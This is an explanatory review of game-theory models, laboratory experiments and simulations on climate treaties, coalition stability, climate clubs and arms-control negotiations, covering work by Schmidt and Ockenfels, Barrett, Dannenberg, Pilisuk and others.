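Others can take advantage of a party that makes a concession on its own, but the party can avoid this by making the concession conditional on the others doing the same. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating contributions to a common project. Each group had four members, who had different amounts of money, benefited differently from the project, and could decline to join the talks.

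Under individual commitments, each party decided only on its own contribution, as in the Paris Agreement. Under complex common commitments, the parties had to agree unanimously on a different amount for each, which is roughly what negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol attempted. Under a uniform common commitment, each party proposed a minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all.

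Two members of each group got back 0.4 units for every unit that anyone invested. If one of these members contributes one more unit alone, it gets back only 0.4. But if all four members each contribute one more unit, it gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With three members the return is 1.2, and with two it is 0.8, which is less than the member put in. A party gains from a matched increase when its return per unit, multiplied by the number of parties making the increase, is more than 1.

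When the lowest proposal applies to everyone, each party can safely propose the level it would like everyone to adopt. If its proposal is the lowest, raising it raises everyone's contribution along with its own. If another party's is lower, that one applies, and the party that proposed more loses nothing. Under individual commitments, a selfish party would commit nothing.

Schmidt and Ockenfels ran the experiment in Munich, once with commitments that the computer enforced and once with commitments that players could ignore. The table shows average commitments and investments as percentages of the level that would have been best for the group.

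| What the parties negotiated | Committed (enforced) | Invested (enforced) | Committed (not enforced) | Invested (not enforced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Complex common commitment | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform common commitment | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The main problem with the complex commitments was that parties often failed to agree. When commitments were enforceable, only 43% of those negotiations produced a deal, because every party preferred a list on which the others contributed more. The deals they did reach were ambitious, at 87% of the best level. Individual commitments avoid such disagreements because they don't require anyone else's consent, but the parties committed too little.

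The last two columns show defection. Players made larger individual commitments when these were not enforced (65% against 40%), but then invested about half of what they had promised. Signatories to unenforced uniform commitments also defected, and total investment fell a third short of what they had promised. Their own shortfall was probably larger, because these averages include any voluntary investments by players who had stayed out of the talks. Even so, groups with an unenforced uniform commitment invested more than groups with an enforced commitment of either other kind.

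Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under a uniform commitment, 14 under a complex one and 11 under individual commitments. That makes sense, because an enforcer can only hold parties to what they promised.

In a separate experiment, all four members had identical resources and benefits. Uniform and complex commitments produced almost the same investment, 57% and 58%, while individual commitments produced 41%. With identical parties, an equal split is an obvious answer, so negotiating a full list is no harder than negotiating one number. The uniform rule's advantage over the complex one therefore depends on differences between the parties.

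One of the researchers, Schmidt, also tested the idea in a much more realistic setting. For *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) organised six one-day conferences with student delegates in Germany and Switzerland. At each conference, two committees negotiated separately, both with delegates for the same ten parties, including the United States, China and the European Union. One committee agreed on a common goal, and each country then chose its own binding cut in emissions. The other negotiated a single carbon price, a charge on emissions that would apply equally to all who signed.

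On average over 2030 to 2050, the carbon-price committees cut emissions by about 20% and those using individual commitments by about 5%, although the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. Both kinds of committee set similarly ambitious goals. Under individual commitments, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia promised more than the common goal required, but most of the other countries promised much less, and Saudi Arabia's delegates planned to increase emissions. No delegate broke a commitment, but the promises fell short because the countries had agreed on a goal without agreeing on who would make the cuts to meet it.

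93% of countries supported the carbon-price resolutions, compared with 80% for the other resolutions. Hofmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a country could avoid the price only by refusing to sign. But the price came with a border tax on imports, which gave fossil-fuel exporters a reason to stay involved, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reciprocity. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered their signatures in exchange for a lower price, and Hofmann and colleagues believe the other countries would probably have set a substantially higher price without them. A rule that applies the same commitment to everyone thus gives reluctant members influence over how ambitious that commitment is.

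### When does talk help?

Researchers often say that communication increases cooperation, and *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment* (2023) refers to a vast amount of evidence for this in public goods games and in games where people share a natural resource. That seems true on average, but in the climate games talk alone is sometimes not enough. All 20 of Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-player groups that faced a widely uncertain threshold for catastrophe exchanged proposals and pledges, yet none avoided it.

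Talk helps most in a coordination game, where players mainly need to know what the others intend and can learn it from their pledges. For example, in Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups, announcements helped rich and poor players settle on how much each would pay toward a known target that they could reach only together.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the effect depends more on who is in the group. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, and talk can keep them contributing. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages helped the more cooperative players keep investing after their group had fallen behind, but did not change the behavior of genuine free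 riders. Barrett and Dannenberg note that some other non-binding arrangements have reduced cooperation in experiments by giving players one more thing to be frustrated about.

Players in most of these games exchanged only numbers or short messages on a screen, and real conversation might have more effect. But the Model United Nations delegates spent about seven hours in the same room, and those who set their own commitments still fell well short of their common goal. They may have been harder to persuade than students playing for themselves, because their instructions were to defend their countries' positions, as real diplomats do.

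What the parties negotiate about may matter more than whether they negotiate. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, every group had three minutes to exchange proposals. Without enforcement, groups that negotiated individual or complex commitments invested 34% of the best level, while groups that negotiated one common number invested 52%. The experiment had no groups without negotiation, so it can't show how much these groups would have invested without exchanging proposals.

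## Who joins a coalition, and what keeps it together?

Players in most of the climate games could withhold their money, but they could not leave the group. Governments can stay out of a treaty and still benefit from what its members do. Economists' standard model of which countries would join a treaty voluntarily predicts small coalitions that achieve little. In laboratory games, many players instead refuse to form a coalition unless everybody joins, which sometimes brings full cooperation and sometimes none.

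### Why the stable coalition is small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) has a version of the model simple enough to work through by hand.

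Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A country that acts alone loses 0.7, so none does, even though each cut gives the ten countries a combined net gain of 2 (ten benefits of 0.3, minus the cost of 1). Now suppose some countries form a coalition and decide together. Its members all cut emissions if that leaves them better off than if none of them did. Outsiders never cut, because each would still lose 0.7 by cutting.

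| Members | What the members do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Cut emissions | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | Cut emissions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 10 | Cut emissions | 2.0 | – | 20 |

A coalition of three would not act, because each member would lose 1 by cutting and gain only 0.9. With four members, each comes out ahead by 0.2. None of them would leave, because the remaining three would stop cutting and the leaver's payoff would fall to 0. A fifth country would not join, because it would get 0.5 as a member but gets 1.2 by staying out. Four is therefore the only size at which a coalition both acts and holds together. The total payoff across all ten countries is then 8 out of a possible 20, and each outsider gets six times as much as each member. A coalition of all ten would fall apart, since a country that left would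 get 2.7 instead of 2.

In Barrett's model, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1/0.3, so the coalition has four members. A larger benefit makes the coalition smaller, because fewer members are needed to make acting worthwhile for them.

| Benefit to each country when one acts | Stable coalition | Total gain from that coalition | Total gain if all ten act |
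|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

Everybody joins a coalition only when there is very little to gain from cooperating. Economists call this the paradox of cooperation. Finus, Furini and Rohrer note in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* that several later papers have repeated this message.

Repeated play can keep two states cooperating, but according to Barrett it doesn't help larger groups much, because carrying out the threat to stop cooperating would hurt the punishers too much for the threat to be believable. Suppose one of the ten countries cheats and then offers to make amends by cutting emissions alone for a round. If the other nine punish it by not cutting their own emissions that round, each gets 0.3. If they forgive it at once, each gets 2. They would be tempted to forgive, and a potential cheat knows this.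 Punishing is in their interest only in groups of up to four countries, the same number as before.

Barrett's model also bears on a dispute about why states comply with treaties. As Barrett describes it, Chayes and Chayes argued that states comply because of a norm, and that treaties seldom impose sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply so readily because they sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett's model assumes that every signatory complies, yet the stable coalition is still small because other countries don't sign.

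Members can try to pay other countries to join. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also found that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries, but that transfers of money can enlarge them. In the example, if a fifth country joined, the first four would gain 1.2 in total and the fifth would lose 0.7, so they could easily compensate it. But each of the four could then leave and let the other three and the newcomer carry on. Expansion therefore requires some countries to commit to staying, as Carraro and Siniscalco point out, but with enough commitment and transfers even full cooperation is possible.

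Some economists are more optimistic. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the "small stable coalitions" thesis with the view that a coalition of all the affected countries can be stable. Stability depends largely on what a country expects the others to do if it leaves. A country that leaves a coalition of ten gains 0.7 if the other nine keep cooperating, but loses 2 if they stop. Barrett's model assumes that they will keep cooperating, because that is in their interest.

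### Would the others carry on?

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players at the University of Amsterdam decide whether to form a coalition. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to put all their points into a common pot. Everyone learned how many were willing, and the willing players then voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a unanimous vote. If it formed, its members shared a cost of 2 points, while outsiders contributed whatever they liked.

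In one version of the game, each of the four players received 0.4 points for every point in the pot. Three members would finish with about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and an outsider who gave nothing would finish with 44. Two members would get only 15 each, so the theory predicts an organisation of three. In the other version, each player received 0.65 points for every point in the pot, and the predicted size is two.

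| Players willing to join | Went ahead when a point paid 0.4 | Went ahead when a point paid 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of 7 cases | 28% of 18 cases |
| 2 | 3% of 34 | 38% of 40 |
| 3 | 23% of 65 | 37% of 59 |
| 4 | 69% of 114 | 91% of 99 |

Players who were willing to join usually turned down an organisation that left somebody out, even when it was large enough to benefit them. Of the organisations that formed, 83% in the first version and 68% in the second included all four players. The theory correctly predicted that very small organisations would rarely form, but not how large they would usually be.

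These refusals were less extreme than they look. Because a single "no" stopped the organisation, three players who each voted yes 61% of the time would go ahead in only 23% of cases. Players also lost little by refusing, since they contributed something even without an organisation. Judging by the average contributions in rounds without one, each player earned about 22.5 points in the first version, less than a point below what a member of a three-player organisation would get.

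Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals mainly by fairness, because people dislike working for a group in which somebody else earns more by doing nothing. If so, players should refuse more often when the pot pays less, because they give up less money by refusing, and the results in the table fit that. But the same four players met 20 times, so they could also have refused in order to make the fourth player join next time, and the experiment can't fully separate the two motives. Whatever their motive, players carried out a threat that the theory of small coalitions treats as empty.

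Giving players the option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points when each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player. When the return was 0.65, the rise from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant. In that version, players who had the option but formed no organisation in a round contributed 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, although this difference was only marginally significant.

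Governments have made similar arguments. Kosfeld and colleagues recall that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without US participation. In 2006, a Dutch government advisory council recommended against following the Kyoto criteria too strictly, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified the protocol.

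### When nobody can refuse

The theory predicts behavior better when players cannot vote after seeing who has joined. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm ran a ten-player game with 500 students in Magdeburg, 100 for each of five sets of rules. Each additional token a player gave cost more than the last. A selfish player would give 5 tokens, and the group would do best if everyone gave 50.

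| Rule | Average coalition size | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition, each player decides alone | – | 12.3 |
| Members must give the amount that is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members must give half that amount | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose minimums, and the lowest binds them all | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part, and the lowest proposal binds them all | 10 | 22.1 |

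The second rule tests Barrett's theory, which predicts three members. The third tests the idea that a less demanding treaty attracts more members. It should have attracted six, but it attracted no more than the strict rule did, so the group got a weaker agreement without gaining members. Letting the members set their own minimum attracted more of them, probably because players knew they could still limit the burden after seeing how many had joined. However, larger coalitions required less of their members relative to what would have been best for them.

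The compulsory version did best by a wide margin, and some of its groups came close to the ideal contribution. No treaty can compel every state to help set its terms, so this result mostly shows how much the groups lost by letting players stay out. People deciding alone also set a high baseline for the coalition rules, giving more than twice what selfish players would. Their contributions fell over the ten rounds, and in the last five the strict coalition did slightly better than they did.

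### Climate clubs

Members of a coalition can make it expensive for other countries to stay out. William Nordhaus proposed this for climate policy in his 2015 presidential address to the American Economic Association. In his "climate club", members adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries that don't, so no country pays the tariff if all of them join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain that his model produces a club of all countries, some, or none, depending on the carbon price and the tariff.

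Suppose that in the ten-country example, each club member imposes a tariff that costs an outsider 0.15 and costs the member nothing, and that members always cut emissions. Joining still costs a country 0.7 on balance, before counting the tariffs it avoids. With four members, staying out costs 0.6 in tariffs, so the next country stays out. With five, it costs 0.75, so the next country joins, and each new member gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to join. The tariffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which a club of ten and no club at all are both stable, and five members are enough to bring in the rest.

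Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt this promise is credible, because fear of retaliation normally restrains countries from raising tariffs. If outsiders retaliate with tariffs of the same size, a country that joins a club of five escapes five tariffs but faces four new ones. With retaliation, joining is worthwhile only once seven others are in. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation always pushes the tipping point above half of the other countries, and it makes the club useless if the gains from trade are too small.

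### What happens when players link trade to cooperation?

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea with groups of five students at two German universities. Each player repeatedly chose between a red card, which contributed to a public good, and a black card, which did not. The instructions did not mention trade or climate. In the ordinary game, every player also received a fixed payoff representing free trade. In the linked game, players who chose different colours lost the gains from trading with each other.

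When the gains from trade were high, players in both the ordinary and the linked game earned 22 tokens each if everyone chose red and 17 if everyone chose black. If two chose red and three chose black, the average payoff was 19 in the ordinary game and 11.8 in the linked one. Linking gave each player a reason to match the majority, but a divided group in the linked game earned much less than a united one.

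Groups played five rounds of the ordinary game, then voted on which game to play for the next five rounds. They voted four times in all. Under the unilateral rule, one vote for linking was enough. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed a majority large enough to reach the tipping point, and those who had voted for it then had to choose red. Each version had 20 groups.

| Gains from trade | Votes needed to link | Groups linked after first vote | Red cards in those groups | Groups linked after last vote | Red cards in those groups |
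|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 5 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High | 3 of 5, binding | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Low | 1 of 5 | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low | 4 of 5, binding | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Groups under the unilateral rule linked quickly but often split. In the version with low gains from trade, where the tipping point was higher, linked groups averaged 10.8 tokens out of a possible 14 after the first vote, compared with 11.3 before anyone had linked. They had accepted the risk of sanctions and, on average, gained nothing. In 15 of the 18 cases in which a linked group failed to coordinate, it did not recover, and either kept linking and failing or abandoned linkage.

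Groups under the multilateral rule were slower to link, although a player could not lose by voting to link if the others played sensibly. Once they had linked, almost everyone cooperated. These groups did better overall when the gains from trade were low, and about equally well when the gains were high. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule in both cases.

Extra versions with a majority vote but no obligation to choose red did no better than the unilateral rule. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that linkage needs a majority that both agrees and commits. Some treaties have a comparable clause that brings them into force only after enough countries have ratified.

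The experiment probably understates the danger of failure. It assumed free trade whenever players did not link, but a failed attempt to link between real countries could start a trade war that outlasts the original dispute. The players were also identical, while real trading partners differ greatly in how much a tariff hurts them.

### Do clubs coerce weaker states?

Barrett and Dannenberg call these arrangements "coercive trade agreements" because members intend the tariffs to harm outsiders until they join. A poor country that depends on exports to the members may have little real choice. A successful club never uses its tariffs, but it can still leave some members worse off. In the example, every country ends with 2 instead of 0, but only because the countries are identical. Suppose one of them gets a benefit of 0.05 from each country's cuts instead of 0.3. If the other nine are in the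 club, it loses 0.5 by joining and 0.9 by staying out, so it joins and ends up worse off than if the club had never existed.

Payments can fix this. The other nine countries gain 2.7 in total from the reluctant country's cuts, so they could cover its loss several times over. Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer supports combining payments with trade restrictions. Industrial countries stood to gain enough from banning the chemicals to do so even on their own. The hard part was making a ban attractive to poorer countries, which Barrett thinks requires side payments, and keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which the trade restrictions helped prevent.

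Another reply is to let more countries decide. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's multilateral rule, no sanctions apply until a large majority has agreed to them, and a treaty binds only the states that join. They add that past rulings suggest the World Trade Organization would look more favourably on multilateral measures than on unilateral ones. The rule protects weaker states from sanctions that one large power decides on alone, but a majority can still impose tariffs on a minority that voted against them.

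Members could also offer lower tariffs to one another instead of raising them against outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this less controversial, but tariffs are already so low that the offer would give countries little reason to join.

Payment is the most convincing of these replies because it deals directly with the harm to the reluctant country. Without it, the objection is strong. Large economies can retaliate against a club's tariffs but small ones mostly can't, so the tariffs would do the most harm to the countries least able to resist them. This unfairness may also be a practical weakness. Kosfeld and colleagues quote Margaret McKean's research on shared local resources, which found that groups who feel cheated stop taking part in decisions and may even damage the resource.

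### Weak states with strong partners

A weaker state can also look for a powerful ally. Beriker and Druckman (1996), in *Simulating the Lausanne Peace Negotiations, 1922-1923*, studied how this affects bargaining. At the Lausanne conference, Turkey, the Soviet Union and the allied powers negotiated a settlement after the First World War. The Soviet Union supported Turkey against Greece and the Allies on passage through the Turkish straits, but Turkey faced the allied coalition largely alone on the rights of minorities.

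Ninety students at George Mason University had 45 minutes to negotiate a deal on four issues concerning the straits. In ten sessions, two equal coalitions faced each other. In another ten, Turkey alone faced Greece and the Allies. In the other ten, only Turkey and Greece were at the table, which never happened at Lausanne.

| | Equal coalitions | Turkey against a coalition | Turkey and Greece only |
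|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that settled all four issues | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average time taken | 33 minutes | 35 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| Greek dissatisfaction with the outcome (7-point scale) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Turkish dissatisfaction with the outcome (7-point scale) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Having a strong partner did not help the weaker sides reach more agreements, and equal coalitions did no better on most measures than unequal ones. Negotiators for Greece and Turkey settled faster and thought better of each other when they met alone. They were also somewhat more satisfied, though that difference was not statistically significant. Beriker and Druckman suggest that great powers may make their smaller partners more competitive, and might help more by convening regional talks than by joining them.

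Beriker and Druckman acknowledge that the design leaves another explanation open. The sessions with only Turkey and Greece had two negotiators, while the others had three or four, and two people can usually finish a discussion sooner. Sessions between two strong states, or between one strong and one weak state, would have helped separate the effect of power from the effect of the number of negotiators.

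Beriker and Druckman also coded the transcripts of the real conference. Turkey's diplomats made a larger share of competitive statements when the Soviet Union backed them than when they faced the Allies alone, and Greece's diplomats were more competitive when their coalition faced only Turkey. Across all three designs, 90% of the student sessions reached the historical compromise on merchant ships and 70% agreed on a demilitarised zone comparable to the treaty's. Half agreed, as the diplomats had, to a Turkish president for the commission overseeing the straits, but only 10% reached the treaty's terms on warships.

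## What did simulated disarmament talks find?

A country that cuts its emissions while others don't loses money, but one that disarms while a rival doesn't may also lose a war. Researchers who simulated disarmament therefore added moves that the climate games lack. In some of their games, players could disarm a little at a time, ask to inspect the other side's arsenal, or launch a surprise attack. Whether two players ended up disarmed depended heavily on how they responded to each other's early concessions. Inspections helped the two sides communicate, but also gave them a new way to deceive each other and something new to argue about.

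### Turning missiles into factories

*Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964) introduced a laboratory game about the arms race. *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, 1965) used it to study why some pairs of players disarm and others don't.

Each player starts with 20 missiles, shown as tokens on a board. The players decide, without seeing each other, how many missiles to convert into factories. Each conversion costs the player who makes it one unit of money and gives the other player two, so a player who converts *m* missiles while the other converts *n* earns 2*n* − *m*. The table shows one player's earnings for some choices.

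| This player converts | Other converts 0 | Other converts 10 | Other converts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |

Whatever the other player does, a player earns most by keeping all 20 missiles. Yet both earn 20 units if both disarm completely, and nothing if neither disarms at all. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 21 choices instead of two, which lets a player test the other's goodwill at little risk. A player who converts five missiles alone loses five units, while one who converts all 20 alone loses 20.

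The players were 128 male students who sat in separate booths and could not talk to their partners. Each of the 64 pairs played 55 games and learned after each one what the other player had done. A unit was worth a fifth of a cent, so two players who disarmed fully in every game would have earned $2.20 each. Half the pairs saw pictures of missiles and factories, while the other half played for the same money with plain white and blue poker chips and heard nothing about an arms race.

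### Which pairs disarmed?

Pilisuk and colleagues sorted the pairs by how they played the last five games. In 26 pairs, which they called Doves, both players converted at least 15 missiles every time and at least 17 on average. In 17 pairs, the Hawks, neither player ever converted more than five. They called the other 21 pairs Mugwumps, an old American word for people who won't take sides.

The players' personalities explained little of this. The students had filled in questionnaires on self-acceptance, appetite for financial and social risk, tolerance of ambiguity, and internationalism, but average scores did not differ reliably between Doves, Hawks and Mugwumps. Pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to become Doves, but this was one positive result among many comparisons and may be due to chance. One keen advocate of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his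 partner's expense. He explained that he felt he ought to disarm but saw too good a chance to make a large profit.

The arms race pictures also made almost no difference, since both halves of the experiment produced about the same numbers of Doves, Hawks and Mugwumps. The pace of the game mattered more. In 15 of the 55 games, players had to make their decision in 20 small moves, converting at most two missiles (or changing two factories back) each time. Their partners saw only the final position, so the slow game was strategically identical to the fast one. Even so, pairs that began with the slow games were much more likely to become Doves than pairs that began with the fast ones.

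Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the situation. They also acknowledged that, because everyone started fully armed, 20 chances to disarm may simply have been harder to resist than one. Starting some pairs disarmed would have separated the two explanations, but they did not try this.

The first few games were already quite different in the pairs that later disarmed.

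| First five games | Doves (26 pairs) | Mugwumps (21 pairs) | Hawks (17 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average missiles converted per player per game | 8.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Pairs in which only one player converted more than half | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs in which one player converted at least 25 more in total | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Players who ended up as Doves were more generous from the start and more likely to risk disarming alone. In many Dove pairs, each player was caught disarmed at least once in the first five games, and each also saw the other disarm further. By the next five games, Dove partners were playing very much alike. If both players converted at least half their missiles in the same early game, even once, the pair usually ended up as Doves.

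Some Hawks also made gestures in the first five games, but their partners didn't respond and the gestures soon stopped. As a group, the Hawks were no more treacherous than the others, and Pilisuk and colleagues describe them as cautious and reluctant to try anything new. Gestures became more common among the Mugwumps in the second five games, but typically only one player in each pair made them.

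The experiment by Pilisuk and colleagues can't establish that quick reciprocation causes disarmament, because they sorted the pairs by how they ended and then looked back at how they began. The pairs that reciprocated early might just have been two people who were already inclined to cooperate. Partners were matched at random yet converged strongly, so they must have influenced each other. To find out how, researchers had to control what one of the players did.

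### Inspection requests and surprise attacks

Disarming first to signal good intentions puts a player at a disadvantage. One player said afterwards that he had taken his partner for a fool and only later understood that the partner was trying to get them both to disarm. Pilisuk and colleagues therefore began work on a version in which players could signal their intentions through inspections, with no loss to either of them.

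Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, describes a game in which a player could ask to inspect the other's level of armament before the move that determined the payoffs. The other player could agree or refuse. Players could also launch a "sudden death" surprise attack.

Players used inspections to communicate their intentions, but also to deceive. The order of play probably made deception easier, since an inspection revealed what a player had before the decisive move. An inspection that requires no sacrifice and commits nobody is close to the cheap talk of the climate games. A player who disarms first gives something up, so the other player has more reason to believe the signal.

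The surprise attacks are the more worrying result. Some players attacked because they feared the other side would, even when their own attack had virtually no chance of succeeding. Greed can't explain this, since they had almost nothing to gain, and telling such players that an attack is unlikely to work wouldn't help.

In two conditions, Pilisuk replaced one player with a stooge who followed a fixed plan. In one plan, the stooge copied whatever the real player had done (tit for tat). In the other, the stooge was conciliatory. Both plans were markedly effective in moving real players toward disarmament. This is better evidence than the 1965 comparison that a partner's responses cause cooperation, because the experimenter chose the stooge's responses.

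Druckman, one of the two researchers behind the Lausanne simulation, reviews many studies in *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility* (1992) which found that people get angry and become less willing to cooperate when a cooperative gesture goes unanswered. He connects this to Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), the psychologist Charles Osgood's proposal for calming the Cold War. Under GRIT, one side makes a series of cooperative moves on its own and expects the other to respond eventually. If several attempts bring no response, it stops. This gives a slow or suspicious rival time to respond but limits how long that rival can take advantage.

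### When each side misreads the other

Pilisuk and colleagues gave every player a printed table of both sides' payoffs, so players could not be mistaken about what the other stood to gain. Governments have no such table, and Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued that the nuclear arms race was therefore better described as a "perceptual dilemma" than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side likes mutual disarmament best but wrongly believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

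Suppose the two sides' real payoffs are those of the coordination game described earlier, with disarming in place of keeping the limit. Side A knows its own payoffs but thinks B would get 5 by arming alone.

| | Both disarm | Only B arms | Only A arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B's real payoff | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B's payoff as A imagines it | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

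A expects B to arm whatever A does, because A believes arming gets B a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if A does not arm, and 1 instead of 0 if A does. So A does best to arm too, which gets it 1 instead of 0. If B makes the same mistake about A, both sides arm. Each then sees the other do what it predicted, so the mistake is hard to discover.

An arms race looks the same from outside in a prisoner's dilemma and a perceptual dilemma, but in a perceptual dilemma, accurate information about what the other side wants could be enough to end it. The Doves' early gestures may have worked partly by supplying such information, although the Doves were playing a true prisoner's dilemma.

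Plous based his argument on a survey of the United States Senate and of stand-ins for Soviet political leaders, and on public declarations by both governments. This evidence is suggestive at best. A politician who would secretly prefer to be the only one armed has good reason to tell a researcher, or the public, that mutual disarmament would be better. The Soviet stand-ins also may not have thought as real Soviet leaders did. Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners more often thought that the superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma, although outsiders could share the misperception that Plous describes.

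### Disagreeing about what matters most

Two sides that both want an agreement may still disagree about what it should deal with first. Bonham (1971), in *Simulating international disarmament negotiations*, tested the effect of such a disagreement. He designed a role-play, with people playing every part, to reproduce the main features of the 1950s disarmament talks. In some negotiations he led the participants to disagree strongly about which of two disarmament issues was more important, while in others he left the participants' priorities alone.

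The negotiators with opposed priorities were more hostile to each other. They made fewer concessions, reciprocated fewer of the concessions they received, and reached fewer major agreements.

This is somewhat surprising, because different priorities should make bargaining easier. If one side cares most about inspections and the other about the number of warheads, each can give way on the issue that matters less to it. Bonham's negotiators seem to have missed many such trades. A party that considers an issue vital may take the other side's indifference as a sign of bad faith, and see a concession the other side could easily make as an evasion. The drop in returned concessions fits this explanation and resembles the pattern among Pilisuk's Hawks, whose first gestures went unanswered.

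Bonham systematically compared his simulation with the real talks and found that their goals, conditions and processes were largely similar. He concluded with some confidence that the results apply to negotiation between nations. Druckman is more cautious about simulations in general, because they can't reproduce every detail of a case or the pressures on real negotiators and their staffs.

Meerts (2014), in *Diplomatic negotiation*, describes a more recent role-play in which players also had conflicting priorities. It took place at a conference for the tenth anniversary of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the worldwide ban on those weapons. About 70 diplomats and scientists split into five groups. In each group, players represented the United States, Russia, China, France, Brazil and South Africa, and negotiated over which of 20 disputed sentences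 to include in a text. The sentences covered issues such as the deadline for destroying old stockpiles and the use of short-notice inspections. Each sentence was worth a different number of points to each country.

The fiercest arguments were about trades. Some delegations thought they could combine certain sentences into a package, while others insisted that the package was against their interests. The five groups had identical texts and scores but reached different outcomes, so a single run of a role-play is a poor guide to what will happen, even when the players' interests are fixed in advance.

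### Rehearsing an inspection

In the laboratory games, one player asks to inspect and the other accepts or refuses. Real inspectors have to negotiate at the border, at the gate of every military base and over every piece of equipment. Meerts also describes how the organisation set up to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty rehearsed these negotiations. The treaty, which bans nuclear explosions, had not entered into force when he wrote, so its inspectors had no real cases to learn from.

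In the organisation's tabletop exercises, a team of inspectors faces a team that plays a country suspected of an underground test. Both teams use maps of an invented place to avoid political trouble. A control team writes a separate scenario for each side, and the inspected side's version contains details unknown to the inspectors. The control team also adds complications such as bad weather, accidents and broken equipment. One day of play covers two or three days of an inspection. The designers deliberately leave little common ground between the teams.

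The first exercise, in 1999, involved more than 40 experts from ten states. The third, in 2003, focused on negotiation. Sixteen experts from twelve states met near Snezhinsk, in the Urals, and spent half a day on each of seven situations, most of them disputes about access.

In the first negotiation, the inspectors wanted to reach the edge of a restricted military site before an army exercise there had finished, because some of their measurements could not wait. The inspected side offered to take two of them to the boundary under escort, with full access later. The inspectors refused and appointed two of their team as legal advisers, who argued at length over the text of the treaty. The inspectors ended up with no agreement and no access, not even the escorted visit they had been offered.

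The next dispute was about flying over an area where a large military exercise was taking place. This time the teams broke the problem into smaller ones, settled the easiest first, and found a solution that suited both. In later cases, the participants learned to let technical experts, or the two team leaders, talk separately. The inspectors concluded that arguing about the treaty's wording did not help them, and that they depended on the inspected state's cooperation because it controlled what happened on the ground.

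These lessons are plausible, but the exercise had no comparison group. The same people went from case to case, so their improvement could have come from practice, easier problems or the change of style. The control team also played the inspected country, and people running a training course may not resist as stubbornly as a government with something to hide.

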